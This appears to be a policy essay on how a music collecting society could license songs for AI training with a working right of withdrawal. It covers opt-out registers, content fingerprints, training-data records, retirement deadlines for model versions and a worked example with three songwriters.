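Developers may lose little by respecting such refusals. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suno launched three new models in September 2026, which it developed with Warner, BMG and the music company Believe. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno that month, so it evidently built the models without licences from two of the three major labels. Those labels' recordings may still have played some part in the new models. But a company that can release a new product without agreements covering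 two such large catalogues can probably do without one songwriter's ballad.

This weakens the case for a law that gives creators no way to refuse. It also means a songwriter who refuses alone shouldn't expect to hurt the company or slow the technology down. Her refusal does keep the company from using her song, which may be all she wanted.

Her refusal can hurt her co-writers more than it hurts the developer. If 5% of songwriters refuse independently of one another, the developer loses about 14% of songs with three writers, and most of the co-writers of those songs would have accepted the money. A society could let them license their shares without her, but then the developer would be using the ballad against her wishes.

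## What would a licence with a working right of removal require?

The AI licences now on offer don't specify what happens to an existing model when a songwriter withdraws her permission. For removal to work, a licence would need a register of works and refusals, software that recognizes copies, and a record of what went into each version of the model. It would also need output filters, deadlines for the company to replace old versions, and outside audits. The EU is considering a register and already makes AI companies publish summaries of their training data, but neither would show a songwriter whether a particular model contains her song.

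### A register of refusals

In July 2026 the European Commission published a study on whether the EU could set up a register of opt-outs from text and data mining. *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) reports that the study found a register feasible and recommended a pilot, with a central search tool linked to industry or national registers. The European Parliament wants the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) to manage the list, without overriding refusals that owners have already made. EUIPO slides by Temmink (2025) also mention a "federated database", which would connect existing records instead of replacing them. The Commission has not yet decided to build a register.

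The register would identify works by their International Standard Content Code (ISCC), a kind of fingerprint. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *TDM registry* explains the steps. A songwriter runs free software that computes a code from her recording, then enters the code in the register with her refusal. A developer who finds the recording online computes its code and looks it up. Because the code comes from the content, it still matches after the file is renamed, compressed, cropped or slightly edited. If the songwriter changes her mind, she edits one record, and the change applies to every copy. A notice embedded in the file would be much harder to update once other people had copied the file.

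Another singer's cover is a different recording, however, so its fingerprint probably won't match. Finding covers requires software that compares compositions, such as the software Neutune used to find reproductions in its music generator's output.

The register also wouldn't decide who owns a work, store copies or sell licences, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. A collecting society would have to add ownership records, the terms of each permission and the date of any withdrawal. In *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*, the publishers' association STM objects that a register would be expensive and would leave open whether AI companies comply. Non-compliance is a serious problem for a public register, but less so for a licence, because a society can sue a licensee for breach of contract.

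### Signals that crawlers can read

A developer can look up a work's fingerprint only after it has a copy of the file. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog, the Commission's study also describes an earlier check without fingerprints, in which the developer checks the register for websites that have opted out and skips them when crawling. A website can also post its own signal for crawlers to read. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is drafting a common vocabulary for these signals. The September 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), has three categories: training a generative model, giving a work to one as input, and search. A website can allow search and forbid training. If two statements about the same work conflict, the stricter one applies, but a contract can override both. A society could therefore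 license a song to one company while publicly signalling to all others not to train on it.

The vocabulary has no term for using an artist's name, imitating a style or withdrawing after training. It is also not binding by itself, since the draft lets recipients decide whether to follow a preference. The working group has not reached consensus even on this short list, and it began cutting disputed terms after an earlier attempt failed, according to notes from an IETF meeting.

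In the EU, AI companies that signed the voluntary Code of Practice have promised to obey robots.txt. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) says the Commission is seeking agreement on other signals too. *Copyright & AI*, from the technology-policy blog Disruptive Competition Project, reports that participants disagreed at the first workshop in June and that the Commission delayed the second. The post opposes signals embedded in files because websites routinely strip them out. The German digital-industry association Bitkom (2026) adds that a signed notice confirms who signed it but not who owns the rights. Both speak for companies that would have to process the signals, but their objections are sound, and they are good reasons for a collecting society to send its licensees a list of songs directly.

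### Recording what went into each model

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a provider to list the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, measured by the amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer. Providers don't have to list individual works, and they disclose little about licensed data. A songwriter might learn that a company scraped a lyrics site, but not whether it used her lyrics. The Commission recommends that providers answer owners' questions about domains missing from the list, but doesn't require it.

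Even this limited duty has had a slow start. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that an exhaustive search found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026. When the Commission's enforcement powers began that August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported progress but said the documents were very difficult to find. OpenAI's summary was on a general help page about the AI Act.

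Providers must update a summary every six months if further training has changed its content, or sooner if the change is significant, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But dropping one licensed song would probably not change the summary. The Commission's AI Office can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, yet it won't check whether the provider used a particular work.

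A licence would therefore need its own, more detailed record. For each version of the model, the company would list the fingerprint of every training file, the date it finalised the list, and any earlier model whose weights or outputs it used. It could keep the list confidential from everyone except an auditor. Before training, it would send the society a hash, a short code computed from the whole list. If anyone later changed an entry, the list would no longer match the hash.

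This costs little and uses existing technology, but it doesn't prove that the company trained on those files and no others. The contract would also have to give the auditor access to the training logs and stored data, and perhaps the right to repeat part of the training.

The European Parliament wants companies to identify every protected work they use, and wants courts to presume that a company used a work if the company hasn't fully disclosed its training data. The music societies of the Nordic countries asked for a similar presumption in their *Position on licensing of generative AI* (2025). A society could put such a presumption in its licence without waiting for a new law. A company that couldn't list the works used to train a model would then pay as if it had trained that model on the society's whole repertoire.

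Somebody should also audit the collecting society. The Council of the EU found that inefficient distribution of money to rights holders was among the breaches national supervisors reported most often, and that only a few member states audit societies in the strict sense.

### Ana, Ben and Chloe

Suppose a society licenses 10,000 songs to a company that runs a music generator. The company trains version 1 in January, sells it from 1 February, and replaces it with version 2 on 1 October. It pays €10 a month for each song used to train the version on sale, plus one cent for each prompt that names a songwriter who permits their name to be used this way. To keep the arithmetic simple, the society deducts nothing. Ana, Ben and Chloe each own one of the songs outright, including the recording.

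Ana licenses everything. Ben licenses training but forbids prompts that use his name. Chloe licenses everything until she withdraws on 15 March. By the end of the year, users have named Ana in 5,000 prompts, and they named Chloe in 500 before she withdrew.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for training | €110 for 11 months | €110 for 11 months | €80 for the 8 months version 1 was on sale |
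| Payment for prompts with the songwriter's name | €50 | Nothing | €5 |
| What the company filters | Nothing at her request | Prompts with his name, from the first day | Prompts with her name and close copies of her song, from 15 March |
| What changes in version 2 | Nothing | The company trains on his song again, but deletes his name from its description | The company leaves her song out |
| What nobody can undo | Songs that users have already made | Songs by users who described his style without naming him | Version 1's use of her song until October, and songs that users have already made |

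Chloe earns €65 of her training money after she leaves. If her payments had stopped in March, the company would have used her song for six and a half months without paying. Tying payment to the model instead of her membership prevents this. It also lets her leave and still be paid for a use she can't yet stop.

Ben's condition is the easiest to meet. The company can block his name the day he signs and unblock it if he changes his mind. The contract should cover misspellings and nicknames, and specify what happens if he shares his name with someone famous. Deleting his name from the song's description before training version 2 makes the model less likely to associate the name with his music. Users could still describe his style, and preventing that would require better technology.

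For Chloe, the licence has to define "retraining" carefully, because if the company makes version 2 by training version 1 further on new songs, version 2 starts with weights her song has already affected. STIM's licence requires new permission for further training as well as for a new version, but permission to use new material doesn't remove the effects of material already used. To honour her withdrawal, the company must train version 2 from scratch or from weights it saved before it used her song.

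The company might also postpone version 2 for years, so a licence should set a deadline for retiring each version, such as 12 months after training, with a daily penalty for missing it. Warner's deal with Suno tied the retirement of old models to the arrival of new ones, and two older versions were still active eight months later.

### Three ways to deal with Chloe's song

The company could wait for version 2, try to make version 1 unlearn the song, or withdraw version 1 immediately. Suppose version 1 brings in €1 million a month.

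| Response in March | Who bears the cost | How an auditor could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for version 2 | Mainly Chloe, whose song stays in use for six and a half months | Check version 2's training list, logs and stored files for copies of her song |
| Apply approximate unlearning | The company pays for the work and the tests; damage to the model may affect customers and other songwriters | Try to make the model reproduce her song, which can show failure but can't prove success |
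| Withdraw version 1 | The company loses about €6.5 million in sales, and the other 9,999 songwriters lose about €650,000 in fees | Check that the service is offline and the company has erased every copy of the weights |

Waiting costs the company almost nothing extra, even if a thousand songwriters withdraw. The auditor can also get fairly strong evidence. If the company kept an honest list and found every copy, her recording had no direct part in version 2.

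In the MusicGen experiment, unlearning mainly damaged music the model was supposed to keep, so it may not be a good way to shorten the wait. It is also difficult to verify. GEMA entered one prompt 176 times to get evidence about one song. If a model reproduced Chloe's song once in every 176 attempts, an auditor who tried 100 times would have a 57% chance of missing it. The auditor would need about 526 attempts for a 95% chance of catching it, and a different prompt might still reproduce the song.

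Withdrawing the model would give Chloe the most complete removal, but the loss would be far out of proportion to the €10 a month her song earns. It would also punish 9,999 people who chose to stay. The threat of withdrawal would still be useful against a company that trained on her song after she had refused, or kept version 1 running after its retirement date.

The best default is probably to remove works when the next version of the model is trained, with a firm deadline and filters in the meantime. Unlearning could be an extra step if tests on that particular model showed that it worked, but it shouldn't extend the deadline. Waiting would still harm Chloe if she objects to her song being in any model at all. More frequent training would shorten the wait, but somebody would have to pay for it.

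She couldn't rely on the AI Act to speed up the removal. For models marketed before August 2025, the Commission's guidelines don't require retraining or unlearning if it is impossible or if retrieving the training data would be a disproportionate burden, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Her protection would have to come from the contract, and a collecting society could already include the dates, payments, name filters, audits and penalties in it. Better technology would mainly help to remove her song sooner and find more of its copies.

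### Disputes between owners

Suppose Chloe wrote her song with someone who wants to keep it in the licence. Under the IETF draft's rule, the stricter preference applies. BMI also lets one co-writer keep a song out of political campaigns, and STIM lets one keep a song out of AI training. A licence could apply the same rule to version 2, while version 1 continued to earn money for both writers. From October the co-writer would lose €5 a month because of Chloe's decision. That seems better than forcing Chloe to take part, at least when the sums are this small.

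The register would also have to show who is refusing. Some respondents to the Council of the EU's survey were unsure who has the authority to opt a work out. It might be the writer, the publisher, the society or the record company, and this may vary with their contracts.

Letting the strictest preference win makes false claims easy to exploit. A rival could register Ana's song as his own and refuse permission for it. Open Future's *CommonsDB Feasibility Study* describes a working prototype that ties each declaration to a supplier with a verified identity, detects conflicting claims and will ask the suppliers to correct them. The prototype holds more than 250,000 declarations, but they came from two cultural organizations, Europeana and Wikimedia Sverige. Handling claims from thousands of strangers competing for royalties would be much harder.

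The licence could treat false refusals and false permissions differently. If somebody falsely refuses on Ana's behalf, she loses €10 a month until the company trains a version with her song. If somebody falsely gives permission for Ben's song, the company may train on it, and he can't undo that until the next version. The society should therefore accept refusals quickly and demand more proof for permissions. It could hold disputed royalties until the parties settle, and make anyone who lies about ownership repay what the real owner lost.

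### Reposted copies, downloads and copied models

If the company deletes the file of Chloe's song that the society supplied but then scrapes a fan's upload, version 2 will still be trained on it. The contract must therefore cover all the company's training data, not only the licensed files.

Suppose the company has 10 million scraped tracks and uses matching software that wrongly flags one in 10,000. It would lose about 1,000 tracks, a small loss for a dataset of that size. The company can therefore exclude doubtful matches from training, whereas an output filter that made many mistakes would annoy customers. Missing a cover or a live recording is a harder problem, because Chloe's melody then stays in the data. Contracts can require a search for covers, but the results depend on how good the software is.

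If the company released version 1's weights for anyone to download in February, Chloe's withdrawal in March would affect only the company's own service. People who had downloaded the model could keep using it, and could run it without Ben's name filter. Keller and Thomson's draft proposes that developers pass on the preferences attached to training works when they distribute a model, but the working group hasn't decided whether to keep that proposal. Passing on the preferences would inform people who downloaded the model but wouldn't remove anything from it. A licence that promises withdrawal should therefore forbid the release of weights. Songwriters like Ana could still sell separate permission for a downloadable model, at a price that reflects its permanence.

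Chloe's song could also affect version 2 indirectly. Suppose the company trains version 2 from scratch without her recording, but uses 100,000 songs that version 1 generated. Some of what version 1 learned from her song may pass into version 2. The company's contract could forbid it to train on the outputs of any version trained on a song that was later withdrawn. After a single withdrawal, the company could then no longer train on any song version 1 generated. A milder term would let it train on those outputs except the ones that closely resemble Chloe's song, though her influence could survive in songs that sound nothing like hers.

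The contract wouldn't bind a stranger who collected songs generated by version 1 from a streaming service and trained another model on them. Under the AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model must name any other general-purpose model on the market whose outputs it used for training. If the stranger's model fell under that rule and he complied, Chloe might learn that it was trained on version 1's outputs. But she couldn't tell how much her song had influenced it, since attribution methods are unreliable even for a single model.
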